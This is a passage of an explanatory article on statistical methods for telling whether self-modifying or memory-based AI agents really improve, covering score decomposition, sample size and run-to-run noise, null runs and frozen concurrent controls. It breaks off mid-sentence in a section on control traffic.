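# Statistical methods for telling whether a continually adapting agent is improving

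## What does it mean for an agent that keeps changing to improve?

An adapting agent is a software system that keeps changing its own behaviour while people use it. Some adapting agents retrain the weights of a neural network on new data. Others keep the weights fixed and rewrite the notes, prompts or program code that steer a language model. Both kinds of change alter the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and the people who run the agent want to know whether the newer policy is better than the older one.

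The obvious evidence of improvement is the agent's score, such as the share of tasks it completes. But a score can change because the agent changed, because its tasks and users changed, or by luck, and in practice all three happen at once. Methods for separating these causes come from statistics, online experiments, medical regulation and reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns from rewards). Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply them to language-model agents that modify themselves.

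An agent using ReasoningBank, a memory system from Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), is a typical case. It works through a series of tasks on websites. Before each task, a search routine finds relevant stored notes and adds them to the language model's instructions. Afterward, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. The system then stores a note on the strategy that worked or a warning based on the failure. The model's weights never change, but the agent acts differently on task 500 than it did on task 1 because its notes have changed. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 48.8% of the time with this memory and 40.5% without it.

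Commercial products now work in a similar way. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory between sessions. In tests by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work, completion rates rose about sixfold. Anthropic did not describe what those tests compared, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from dreaming.

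*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that agents should keep learning after release. Most deployed systems train first and then stay fixed until someone retrains them. The paper argues that this wastes information when a system still receives a reward signal in use and the world is too complex for any policy it could hold to be optimal. It names four sources of change after release: the agent's actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes; the surroundings change by themselves, through seasons or worn hardware; goals change; and situations arise that training never covered. Its examples include Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool with over 400 million requests a day, whose developers gather feedback and update the model in cycles of one and a half to two hours. The paper concedes that a program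 that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, and that periodic retraining is a kind of learning rule.

Their argument implies that improvement is hard to measure, because a world that changes enough to make a fixed policy obsolete also changes enough to raise or lower the score whatever the agent does.

### Splitting a change in score

Let πₜ stand for the agent's policy at time t, and wₜ for the world at that time: the mix of tasks and users, and the rules that decide what counts as success. The *value* V(π, w) is the average success rate that policy π would reach over the whole population of tasks in world w. The observed score is then

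Sₜ = V(πₜ, wₜ) + εₜ

where εₜ is *noise*, the difference that chance makes. It has more than one source. The agent meets only a sample of the possible tasks, and a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, ran an unchanged agent four times over the same 40 coding tasks. In one series it solved 62.5%, 62.5%, 65.0% and 52.5% of them. Neither the agent nor the tasks had changed, so the ten-point fall from the first pass to the last was chance alone. Learning adds randomness of its own, because two runs of the same learner from the same start can store different lessons. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) keeps this run-to-run variation apart from noise in the evaluation.

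In a hypothetical example, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop, and the shop then redesigns its website. The invented figures below give the true value, without noise, of the agent before and after it learned, each in the world before and after the redesign.

| | Old world | New world |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60% | 50% |
| New agent | 61% | 58% |

The shop's records contain the old agent in the old world and the new agent in the new one, 60% and then 58%. They look like a slight decline. With the other two cells, the change of −2 points splits into parts:

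- the policy part, V(π₁, w₀) − V(π₀, w₀) = 61 − 60 = +1
- the world part, V(π₀, w₁) − V(π₀, w₀) = 50 − 60 = −10
- the interaction, V(π₁, w₁) − V(π₁, w₀) − V(π₀, w₁) + V(π₀, w₀) = 58 − 61 − 50 + 60 = +7

The interaction is the part of the agent's change that helps only in the new world. Here the agent learned to navigate the redesigned pages, which gave it almost no benefit on the old ones. In the new world, the agent is 58 − 50 = 8 points better than its old version, which is the sum of the policy part and the interaction.

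A rising score can also hide a decline in the agent. Suppose the score rises from 60% to 66% because customers have started to send simpler requests, but the old agent would have scored 68% on those requests. The simpler requests account for a gain of 8 points, and the agent's own change for a loss of 2. Anyone who looked only at the score would credit the agent with a gain of 6 points.

Both mistakes happen because ordinary records don't show how the old agent would perform in the new environment. The direct way to measure this is to run a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the earlier policy, alongside the adapting agent.

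The amount of change credited to the agent also depends on the order in which the changes are counted. The agent's contribution is +1 if the agent changes first and +8 if the world does. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which attributes a fixed model's change in performance to particular shifts in its data, handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. In the refund example, this would give the agent (1 + 8)/2 = +4.5 and the world (−10 − 3)/2 = −6.5, which add up to the total change of −2. This divides the change fairly but is a poor guide to choosing an agent. The shop needs an agent for its current website, so the +8 is what matters. The +1 would matter only if the old site might come back.

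Experiments show that the world part and the interaction can both be large. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested memory-based agents and plotted the success rate of an agent with no memory as it went through web tasks in their default order. On two of the three task sequences plotted, its success rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about the 150th task, because the later tasks are harder. An agent that learned steadily through such a sequence could still show a falling score.

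Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, tested an agent that builds up written skills from its experience with spreadsheets, both before and after training and on both clean and padded requests. On clean requests the initial agent scored 79.58% and the trained one 90.00%. When the researchers padded the requests with irrelevant but harmless text, the initial agent scored 83.75% and the trained one 77.50%. Training therefore raised the score by 10.42 points on clean requests and lowered it by 6.25 points on padded ones, an interaction of −16.67 points. An operator who saw only the initial agent on clean requests and the trained agent on padded ones would have recorded a fall of about 2 points and missed both the gain and the loss from training. These figures deserve some caution because they cover one method on one benchmark. Padding also appeared to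 help the untrained agent by about 4 points, and since there is no obvious reason irrelevant text would do that, some of this may be chance.

It is often useful to split the world part further, into changes in the tasks that arrive and changes in the right response to the same task. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two for a fixed model, using the example of a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. The calculation moves from West Virginia's cases to a mix of cases found in both states, then replaces West Virginia's relation between case and outcome with Maryland's on that mix, and finally moves to Maryland's own cases. The differences between steps add up to the total change. Economists have split gaps between groups in a similar way since 1973, using a method that *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*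 (2024) identifies as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

These calculations all assume that the new world would have been the same whichever agent was running. Behdin and colleagues' first source of change violates that assumption. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, it also moves the driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. For such a system, "the old agent in the new world" is ambiguous because the new agent's actions partly created the new world.

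### When does a world count as unchanged?

In an unchanging world, the world part and the interaction are both zero, so any change in the score beyond noise comes from the agent. But the usual definition of "unchanging", that the chances of reward stay the same over time, is too loose.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that the same environment can be described as changing or as fixed. Their example is a *bandit*, the simplest model of learning from rewards, in which an agent picks one of several actions at each step and sees only that action's reward. Suppose there are two actions. Action 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 at every step. For action 2, a fair coin toss before each step sets the probability of a reward to either 0 or 1. We can describe action 2's reward probability as changing constantly or as fixed at one half. No agent could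 tell the two descriptions apart, so a definition that labels one as changing and the other as fixed is faulty.

Their own definition refers only to rewards. A bandit is *stationary* if, for every sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T and any two choices of distinct time steps, t₁, …, t_T and t′₁, …, t′_T, the rewards from taking those actions at the first set of times have the same joint distribution as the rewards from taking them at the second. The distribution of rewards from a series of actions then depends on the actions but not on when the agent takes them. The coin-toss bandit is stationary under this definition.

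The word "joint" matters because steps with the same odds can still be related in a way that depends on timing. Suppose the coin for action 2 is tossed at only 1% of steps, and the last result stands in between. Each step on its own still offers an even chance. But neighbouring steps now agree 99.5% of the time, while steps a thousand apart agree about half the time, so the bandit is non-stationary. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, warn that probability theory uses the term differently. There, a process like this one counts as stationary because its overall pattern is the same in every period. For an agent, it counts as non-stationary because the conditions the agent has learned about may later change.

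By the same test, a benchmark whose tasks come in random order is a stationary world even though some tasks are much harder than others, but the easy-to-hard sequence that Ye and colleagues examined is not.

A world may change slowly or suddenly. *Drift* is gradual change in the tasks, users or rewards, such as customers slowly taking up a new product. A *regime change* is abrupt and lasting, like the shop's redesign. Writers on data streams tend to use "concept drift" for both. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) lists abrupt, gradual and incremental forms, and recurring ones in which old conditions return. It also distinguishes virtual drift, which brings new kinds of case but leaves the old answers correct, from real drift, which makes some old answers wrong. An agent can handle virtual drift by adding to its memory, but it must discard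 something to handle real drift.

Some changes affect the score a lot but matter little to the choice between policies. Min and Russo model each action's reward as the sum of a part shared by all actions and a part specific to that action. In their simulated example, the shared part fluctuates widely, but the best action changes only five times in 1,000 periods. Similarly, if all of a shop's customers become harder to please in December, every agent's score drops but the differences between agents stay the same.

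### Four meanings of improvement

People who know all four values in the table can still disagree about whether the refund agent improved, because they may be asking different questions.

A developer with a benchmark usually takes "improving" to mean *getting better on a fixed set of tasks*. The agent went from 60% to 61% on the old website's tasks, so in this sense it improved by one point. Using a fixed set removes the effect of changes in the world from the comparison, but it measures performance under conditions that may no longer exist. The gains may also not carry over to other conditions. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated trading tasks to compare nine methods with an agent that never updates. Four methods beat that agent on new tasks similar to those they had learned from but did worse than it when the researchers changed the market information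 or the opponents, though two of those shortfalls were small enough to be chance.

For an operator deciding today which version to run, the agent has improved if it now performs better than a frozen copy. By that standard, it improved by 8 points.

A third reading is *closer to the best possible now*. Suppose that the best policy within the agent's reach would have scored 63% on the old website and would score 75% on the new one, because the redesign made good service easier. The agent used to be 3 points short of the best and is now 17 points short. It does better than its old self would now, but it has fallen further behind the best policy within its reach. Researchers call the sum of these shortfalls over time dynamic regret.

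The remaining meaning is a better *learning procedure* rather than a better snapshot. The procedure is the rule that turns experience into the next policy, and a snapshot is the policy at one moment. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) seeks a memory-update rule and an action-selection rule that together maximise the average score over the last W of K attempts. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) average over the whole stream of attempts instead. They report 59.9% for their learning agent and 46.5% for a static one on a set of web tasks that each agent met five times. The choice of average matters because a learner that experiments widely at first and does well later scores higher on the final attempts than on the whole stream.

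One good snapshot of an agent is weak evidence that the procedure for updating it is good. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points on average with the tasks in their default order, but lowered it by 4.5 points when they shuffled the order.

The distinction is clearest for agents that rewrite their own code, including the part that proposes the next rewrite. If the old and new refund agents both kept learning in the new world for a month, the old one might reach 66% and the new one only 62%, because its notes lead it to repeat habits it formed on the old site. The new agent would then be better to use today but worse to build on. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues (2025) with identifying this mismatch between benchmark performance and the potential for further improvement. Wang and colleagues responded by judging an agent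 by the performance of all its descendants. The experiments in *Hyperagents* (2026) compare a version of the system that may revise its own method of making changes with one that must keep the original method throughout, so that the difference between them reflects improvement in the method itself.

### What a test can and cannot settle

Scores are noisy, so each of these comparisons ends in a statistical test. The test measures how surprising the data would be if the *null*, the hypothesis that there is no improvement, were true. Its *false positive rate* is the probability that it detects an improvement when there is none, which researchers often set at 5% by convention. Its *power* is the probability that it detects an improvement of a given size when there is one. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share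 of repeated experiments, usually 95%.

Suppose the new refund agent completes 58 of 100 requests on the redesigned site. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes the old agent's 50%. If each agent handled its own 100 requests, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the true 8-point difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take around 600 requests per agent.

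Low power also limits what can be concluded from a negative result. Ye and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with a memory-free agent over three runs each in the default order and found a 1.5-point gain, with a p-value of 0.23. If the memory made no difference, a difference at least that large would occur about 23% of the time. The result is too weak to establish a gain, and with so few runs it is also too weak to rule out a gain of a point or two.

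## How often does noise look like improvement?

Researchers usually report small gains for self-improving agents. *The Resolution Hypothesis* collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one run of the learning process. A gain of that size is good evidence of improvement only if chance alone would rarely produce it.

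### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose that an agent completes half of its tasks, and that an update raises its true success rate to 52%. A developer who tests each version on its own random set of tasks needs about 9,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. The formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The square bracket measures how much single attempts vary. The two constants count *standard errors*, the typical size of the chance error in the measured gain. A gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true gain has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that line for 80% of experiments to clear it. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800. Because the gain enters as a square, detecting a gain half as large takes four times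 as many tasks.

The developer can manage with far fewer tasks by running both versions on the same ones. Much of the variation in a score comes from the tasks, some of which are easy for any version and some too hard for all of them. When the versions get different tasks, one may happen to draw more of the easy ones. Sharing tasks removes that source of luck. A task that both versions solve, or both fail, then provides no evidence about which is better, and only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If d is the share of tasks on which they disagree and δ is the true gain, the number of tasks is

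n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If both versions attempt the same tasks and disagree on 10% of them, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 1,950 tasks, or 3,900 attempts in all instead of 19,600. The versions would disagree on about 195 tasks, and on average only the new version would succeed on 117 of these and only the old one on 78. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for such data, compares this split with fair coin tosses. In 195 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √195 ≈ 14. The difference here is 39, or 2.8 times as large.

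The table gives the number of tasks per version, starting from a 50% success rate.

| True gain | Different tasks | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,700 | 7,840 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,920 | 1,950 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 620 | 310 |

The saving depends on how often the two versions agree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) pointed out for language-processing systems. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, well short of the factor of five in the example. Two versions of one agent probably agree more often than two unrelated models do. Kotawala also warns against a common mistake, which is to adjust a calculation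 tool's output for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. With three of the five tools he checked, this gives half the correct number of tasks, or 515 instead of 1,028 in his worked example.

An unchanged agent's results also vary from run to run. Ye and colleagues ran the same web agent three times on the 812 tasks of WebArena. It solved 65.4% of them at least once but only 43.3% all three times. The outcome therefore varied on 22% of the tasks, so any two runs disagreed on about 15% on average. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,900 tasks even if the update adds no further disagreement, and WebArena's 812 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 3.8 points or more. Averaging several attempts per task reduces the part of the noise that comes from the agent, so the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024)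 includes the number of attempts per task.

All these figures assume that tasks are independent. Kotawala compared adjacent entries in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions, and found 4 of the 9 gaps too small for the test to resolve. When he accounted for the tendency of results to be correlated within a subject, the number rose to 6.

### Why a whole run counts as one observation

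In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an unchanging agent's score varies between runs by running each of their coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Across these 60,000 attempts, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Bjarnason and colleagues observed a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, at which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

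Ye and colleagues measured how much learning adds to this variation. They tested ReasoningBank and an older method, Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step recipes from successful attempts. They used three benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that require looking at images; and SCUBA, which covers administrative work in customer-management software. For each method and benchmark, they made three complete runs, in which the agent built up its memory as it worked through all the tasks. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, they repeated this with the tasks in two shuffled orders.

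Over two methods and twelve groups of tasks, the standard deviation of the three scores was higher with memory than without it for the same agent in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of them it was more than half again as high. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, which take place on a code-hosting site, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that learning always widens the spread, because a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate. If memory had no effect on the spread, it would still rise in 17 or more of 24 cases about 3% of the time, and more often in practice because both methods are compared with the same memory-free runs. When Ye and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other language models, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5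 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would give. The spread was large with every model, though. With GPT-OSS-120B, the best and worst of three runs on one group of tasks differed by 13.2 points.

The average gains were also hard to interpret. On WebArena in the default order, three more runs of each agent changed ReasoningBank's gain from 1.5 to 1.4 points and its p-value from 0.23 to 0.07. The 4.5-point loss under shuffling is an average over two orders, in which ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7% against the memory-free agent's 54.8%. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead of the memory-free agent in both shuffled orders. Two shuffles per benchmark are too few to estimate how the method performs in a typical order, but on WebArena, changing the order had a larger effect than adding memory did in the default order.

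Early luck has such large effects because a learning agent acts on its past experience. Ye and colleagues found an example among WebArena's map tasks. The map site sometimes failed to load a route, and the agent then guessed the driving time using the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The guess gave the right answer to a task asking whether it is possible to drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour, so the system stored a note recommending the method. The agent retrieved the note in later tasks and used the method again. The earlier the note entered memory, the more often the agent relied on it, so a page failing to load near the start could influence the rest of the run.

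The tasks in a run are not independent evidence, because they all share the same early luck. If the outcomes of any two tasks in a run have correlation r, the variance of the average over m tasks is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent tasks. With 800 tasks and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 9, and the 800 tasks carry about as much information as 89 independent ones. Even a million tasks would carry no more information than 100 independent ones, so averaging out the early luck requires more runs.

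*The Resolution Hypothesis* gives the number of runs. Let σ² be the variance from evaluating the same finished agent again, and τ² the variance in true quality between the agents that separate runs of one method produce. The number of runs per method is then

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / δ²

Testing each finished agent more thoroughly reduces σ² but doesn't change τ². In the paper's 1,030 runs, which covered seven learning methods, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3 points. At these noise levels, detecting the median published gain of 3.4 points takes about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of the four benchmarks and 23 on the noisiest. With one run per method, as in most published tables, the best of four methods would rank first only 33% of the time on the noisiest benchmark, compared with 25% for a random guess.

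An operator who wants to know whether one finished agent beats the old version on today's tasks needs to consider only the variance σ², and can use the calculation by tasks. But a researcher who claims that a way of learning works needs several runs, each with its own task order. Replication may not cost much. One pass through WebArena's 812 tasks cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so 20 runs of each of two versions would cost around $1,000.

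Runs can be paired too. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn a series of biomedical tasks, uses the same eight task orders for every method and compares the methods order by order with a *sign-flip test*. If two methods are equally good, the difference between them in each order is as likely to be positive as negative. Eight orders give 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of patterns whose average difference would be at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The real pattern and its reverse always count, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. With three orders it would be 2/8 = 0.25, so even a method that won every time could not reach the 5% level.

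### A frozen model that appears to learn

Formulas like these work for averages, whose noise is well understood, but many researchers now ask which individual problems a model has learned or lost. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured what this kind of analysis shows when nothing has changed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on its own answers to mathematics problems, and ran an untrained copy through the same evaluation.

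A common way to track individual problems is to test the model on each one once before and once after training, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. On 200 problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn 6 and lose 9 between two such evaluations. Without this control, a researcher who saw the same numbers for a trained model might have concluded that training made it lose three problems for every two it learned.

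A model that always chooses the most likely word should give the same answer every time. In practice, servers process requests in batches, and the rounding in the arithmetic can depend on the batch. A tiny difference can change one word, and then the rest of the answer. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by posing the 200 problems twice with 64 requests in progress at once, and twice with one request at a time. Sixteen verdicts changed with 64 at once, and 4 changed with one at a time. Batching therefore caused most of the changes, and the remaining 2% may come from other customers' requests on the same servers. Drawing 128 answers per problem, and recording a change only when the share of correct answers moved clearly past one half, cut the false changes from 15 to 1.

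Another measure is meant to separate new ability from greater consistency. A problem counts as "expanded" if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this to 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The untrained model failed 25 of them on every attempt in one evaluation, then solved 7 of those 25 in another, an expansion rate of 28% without any training. This can happen because 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 28% chance (0.99¹²⁸) of failing all 128 attempts, and a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128.

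Each of the seven "expansions" rested on a single correct answer, and requiring two correct answers reduced the count to zero. But that zero came from one comparison of 25 problems. The study contained ten other evaluations of the untrained model, because each training experiment began with one. Together with the starting evaluation from the first comparison, these made 110 ordered pairs, with one evaluation treated as "before" and another as "after". Over these pairs, the stricter rule still reported expansion on 5.8% of the unreached problems. One self-training method had scored 4.8% under this rule, which would look like a small real gain against a null of zero but is below the rate found without any training.

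Xu and colleagues then abandoned thresholds. They pooled the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and used Fisher's exact test to compare each problem's baseline count with the trained model's count out of 128. The test directly calculates how often chance would produce a rise at least as large as the one observed. Because they ran 60 tests at once, they limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged problems. To check the procedure, they treated each of the eleven evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model and ran the same test. It flagged no problems, though zero false alarms in eleven trials is compatible with a rate of up to 24% per trial.

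The new test detected real changes. Among 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 in each of three runs, while training on the model's own answers improved 0 to 2. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Training also caused real losses. Out of 1,163 problems, many of them chosen for being neither reliably solved nor reliably failed, two self-training methods lost 88 and 106, compared with a median of 8 for an untrained copy. The run that lost 106 problems also raised average accuracy by 5.6 points.

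These nulls depend on how many times the researchers evaluated the untrained model. The untrained copy lost 5 of the 1,163 problems when Xu and colleagues evaluated it twice, and a median of 8 when they evaluated it four times, as they did the trained models. With four evaluations, their estimate of the null for the two-answer rule could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. They needed nine evaluations for the estimate to stay within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven.

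### Personalisation in a world without it

Some learning systems can't be evaluated again under the same conditions, because their data come from people's lives. HeartSteps was a trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each of 91 users a suggestion to be active. It learned separately for each user and sent suggestions more often when it forecast that they would lead to more steps. For some users the forecasts looked strikingly consistent, as if the algorithm had discovered what worked for them. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked in *Did we personalize?* how often such patterns would arise by chance.

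There was good reason to suspect chance. Each forecast draws on all of the user's earlier data, so a few lucky days can keep the forecasts positive for weeks. The forecasts also influence which actions the algorithm takes, and therefore which data it learns from next.

Ghosh and colleagues scored each user by the share of days on which the algorithm forecast a benefit from sending a suggestion. They called a user "interesting" if the share was at least 90% or at most 10%, since either result suggests that the algorithm had settled on an answer. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 were interesting. To find out how many would be interesting by chance, they did the following:

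1. They fitted a model of each user's step counts to the data from the trial.
2. They set the effect of a suggestion to zero in the model, and kept the user's recorded circumstances and the unexplained ups and downs in their steps.
3. They reran the learning algorithm from its original starting point in this simulated world, with new random choices about when to send suggestions.
4. They counted the interesting users, and repeated the whole simulated trial 500 times.

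About 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so the total alone is not evidence of personalisation. But for 17 of the 18 users, the forecasts consistently favoured sending suggestions, and none of the 500 simulated trials had that many such users. The simulated trials tended to produce users for whom suggestions seemed not to help, and the real trial had only one. Splitting the count by direction is the sort of choice that can turn a null result into a positive one, but this result would survive a correction for a few such choices, because no simulated trial matched it. When users were considered individually, chance was an unlikely explanation for the results of 13 of the 18 and a plausible one for the other 5.

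The same approach can test whether the algorithm learned to respond to a particular circumstance. For this test, Ghosh and colleagues ran simulations that removed only that circumstance's influence on the benefit of a suggestion. The algorithm consistently distinguished times of day when recent activity had been more variable from times when it had been less variable for 39 of 60 users, and being at home or work from being elsewhere for 7 of 12 users. Both counts were higher than in any simulated trial. The designers had also expected a user's engagement with the app to matter, but the algorithm showed a consistent difference for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance produced in the simulations.

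These conclusions depend on the simulation being realistic. Ghosh and colleagues assumed that the algorithm's own model of step counts was correct and did not change over time. They also treated most of the users' circumstances as fixed, although a suggestion to walk can affect how active and engaged a user is later.

### Measuring the null for a whole pipeline

Xu et al. and Ghosh et al. used the same basic method. They took the whole process that had produced a result, reran it in a setting where no improvement was possible, and recorded the outcome. If b of B such null runs match or beat the real result, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), which counts the real result as one more draw from the null. A single null run therefore can't give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs.

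The null run has to include every source of randomness that affects the claim. A frozen model reproduces evaluation noise but not the randomness of learning. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, three runs of the same self-training method on the same data changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Comparing the best of these runs with a frozen copy could show that this model had improved, but it would reveal little about the method. A null run for the method has to keep learning, as the HeartSteps algorithm did, in an environment where there is nothing useful to learn.

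For an agent with a memory, a developer could build such a null by replacing the stored notes with notes from unrelated tasks. Suppose the refund agent learns for a month in a simulated shop and gains 4 points. The developer repeats the month 19 times with unrelated notes, and the agent gains 4 points or more in 3 of the repeats. The p-value is (3 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.2, so a gain this large would not be unusual by chance. Each repeat must also apply the same decision rules the developer used, such as stopping when the score looks good or keeping the best of several updates.

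## What does comparison with a frozen copy show?

Because an operator can't serve last month's customers again with the agent's learning switched off, the operator can instead run a frozen copy as a control alongside the adapting agent. In this *concurrent* design, the operator randomly assigns each incoming task to one version or the other. Apart from chance differences, both versions then get the same kinds of customers, on the same website, in the same week.

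The difference between their success rates estimates

V(πₜ, wₜ) − V(π₀, wₜ)

where π₀ is the frozen policy. The same world appears in both terms, so drift that affects both versions equally cancels. A change that hurts only the old version still counts, as in the refund agent's 8-point lead on the redesigned site.

The control's policy is fixed, so any lasting change in its score comes from the world. A control that has run since the agent's release therefore directly measures the world's part of the change. The only score that running the control doesn't help measure is the new agent's score in the old world, which nobody can observe live once the old site has closed.

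A before-and-after comparison assumes that the world stayed the same. A concurrent control instead relies on three conditions that the operator can mostly arrange. The operator must assign tasks to the two versions at random, the copy must really be fixed, and neither version may affect the other. The last condition fails when the versions share training data, a problem covered in the next section. If the agent remembers its users, the operator has to randomly assign whole users rather than single tasks. Requests from one user then provide less information than the same number of independent requests. The same is true of tasks within a single learning run.

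Operators often start a new version on a small share of traffic and raise the share as they gain confidence, which can bias the comparison if conditions change over time. Suppose that two equally good versions both complete 70% of tasks in the first week and 50% in the second, after a redesign. The new version gets 10% of 1,000 tasks in the first week and half of 1,000 in the second. Over both weeks it completes 320 of 600 tasks, or 53%, and the old version completes 880 of 1,400, or 63%. The new version looks ten points worse because a larger share of its tasks came from the harder week. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) recommends two remedies for the same problem in medical trials. Analysts can compare the versions within each period and then combine the results, or weight each outcome by one over the probability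 that the task was assigned to the version that handled it. Either method gives a difference of zero here.

### Controls from an earlier time

Suppose an operator releases a new version after the control has already handled a month of tasks. Including that month's results would give a larger control group without running more tasks. Medical statisticians also have to decide whether to use earlier control results in *platform trials*, in which new drugs join and leave a running trial that has one shared control group. For a drug that joins late, the *concurrent controls* are the control patients who enrolled while the drug was in the trial, and the *non-concurrent controls* are those who enrolled before it joined.

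Simply pooling the two groups gives a biased answer if outcomes drift. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analysed a method that corrects the older data with the help of another treatment that was present in both periods. It estimates the control's score in the second period as

(1 − ρ) × C₂ + ρ × [C₁ + (A₂ − A₁)]

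where C₁ and C₂ are the control's average scores in the two periods, and A₁ and A₂ are those of the other treatment. The square bracket takes the old control score and shifts it by the change in the other treatment's score. The weight ρ depends on the group sizes. If the control and the other treatment have equally large groups in both periods, ρ is 1/4, and the estimate has 25% less variance than one from concurrent controls alone.

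The correction works only if time affects the control and the other treatment equally. For example, the frozen refund agent might fall from 60% to 50% after the redesign, while another frozen version, A, starts at 62%. If A also loses 10 points, the bracket gives 60 − 10 = 50, which is right. If A drops to 44%, the bracket gives 42 and the combined estimate is 48, so a new version that scores 58% appears to lead by 10 points instead of 8. If A is still learning rather than frozen and recovers to 58%, the combined estimate is 51.5 and the lead shrinks to 6.5 points, which makes an adapting agent a poor measure of drift.

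Whether two agents have drifted "equally" also depends on the scale. For outcomes that are either success or failure, Bofill Roig and colleagues used a model in which time multiplies the odds of success. A fall from 60% to 50% cuts the odds from 1.5 to 1, and an equal drift in this model would take an agent from 90% to about 86%, not 80%. In simulations with a nominal false positive rate of 2.5%, the actual rate passed 10% in some cases where the other treatment was harmful and its trend differed from the control's. Stopping a treatment early can also add bias. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) proposes a new estimator that removes much of this bias.

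Regulators are wary of older controls. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022) reviewed 37 regulatory guidelines, 30 of which raised the concern that the groups might not be comparable. An FDA summary sheet advises platform trials to generally use only concurrent controls for their main comparisons. The case for older data is strongest when subjects are scarce, as in rare diseases. An online agent with thousands of tasks a week seldom has that problem, and its environment may change faster than a disease does.

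### How much traffic the control needs

A live task usually goes to only one version, since a customer can't receive the same refund twice. The paired designs that save so many tasks on benchmarks are then unavailable. If N tasks arrive, a share f goes to the control, and both versions succeed with probability close to p, the standard error of the difference is

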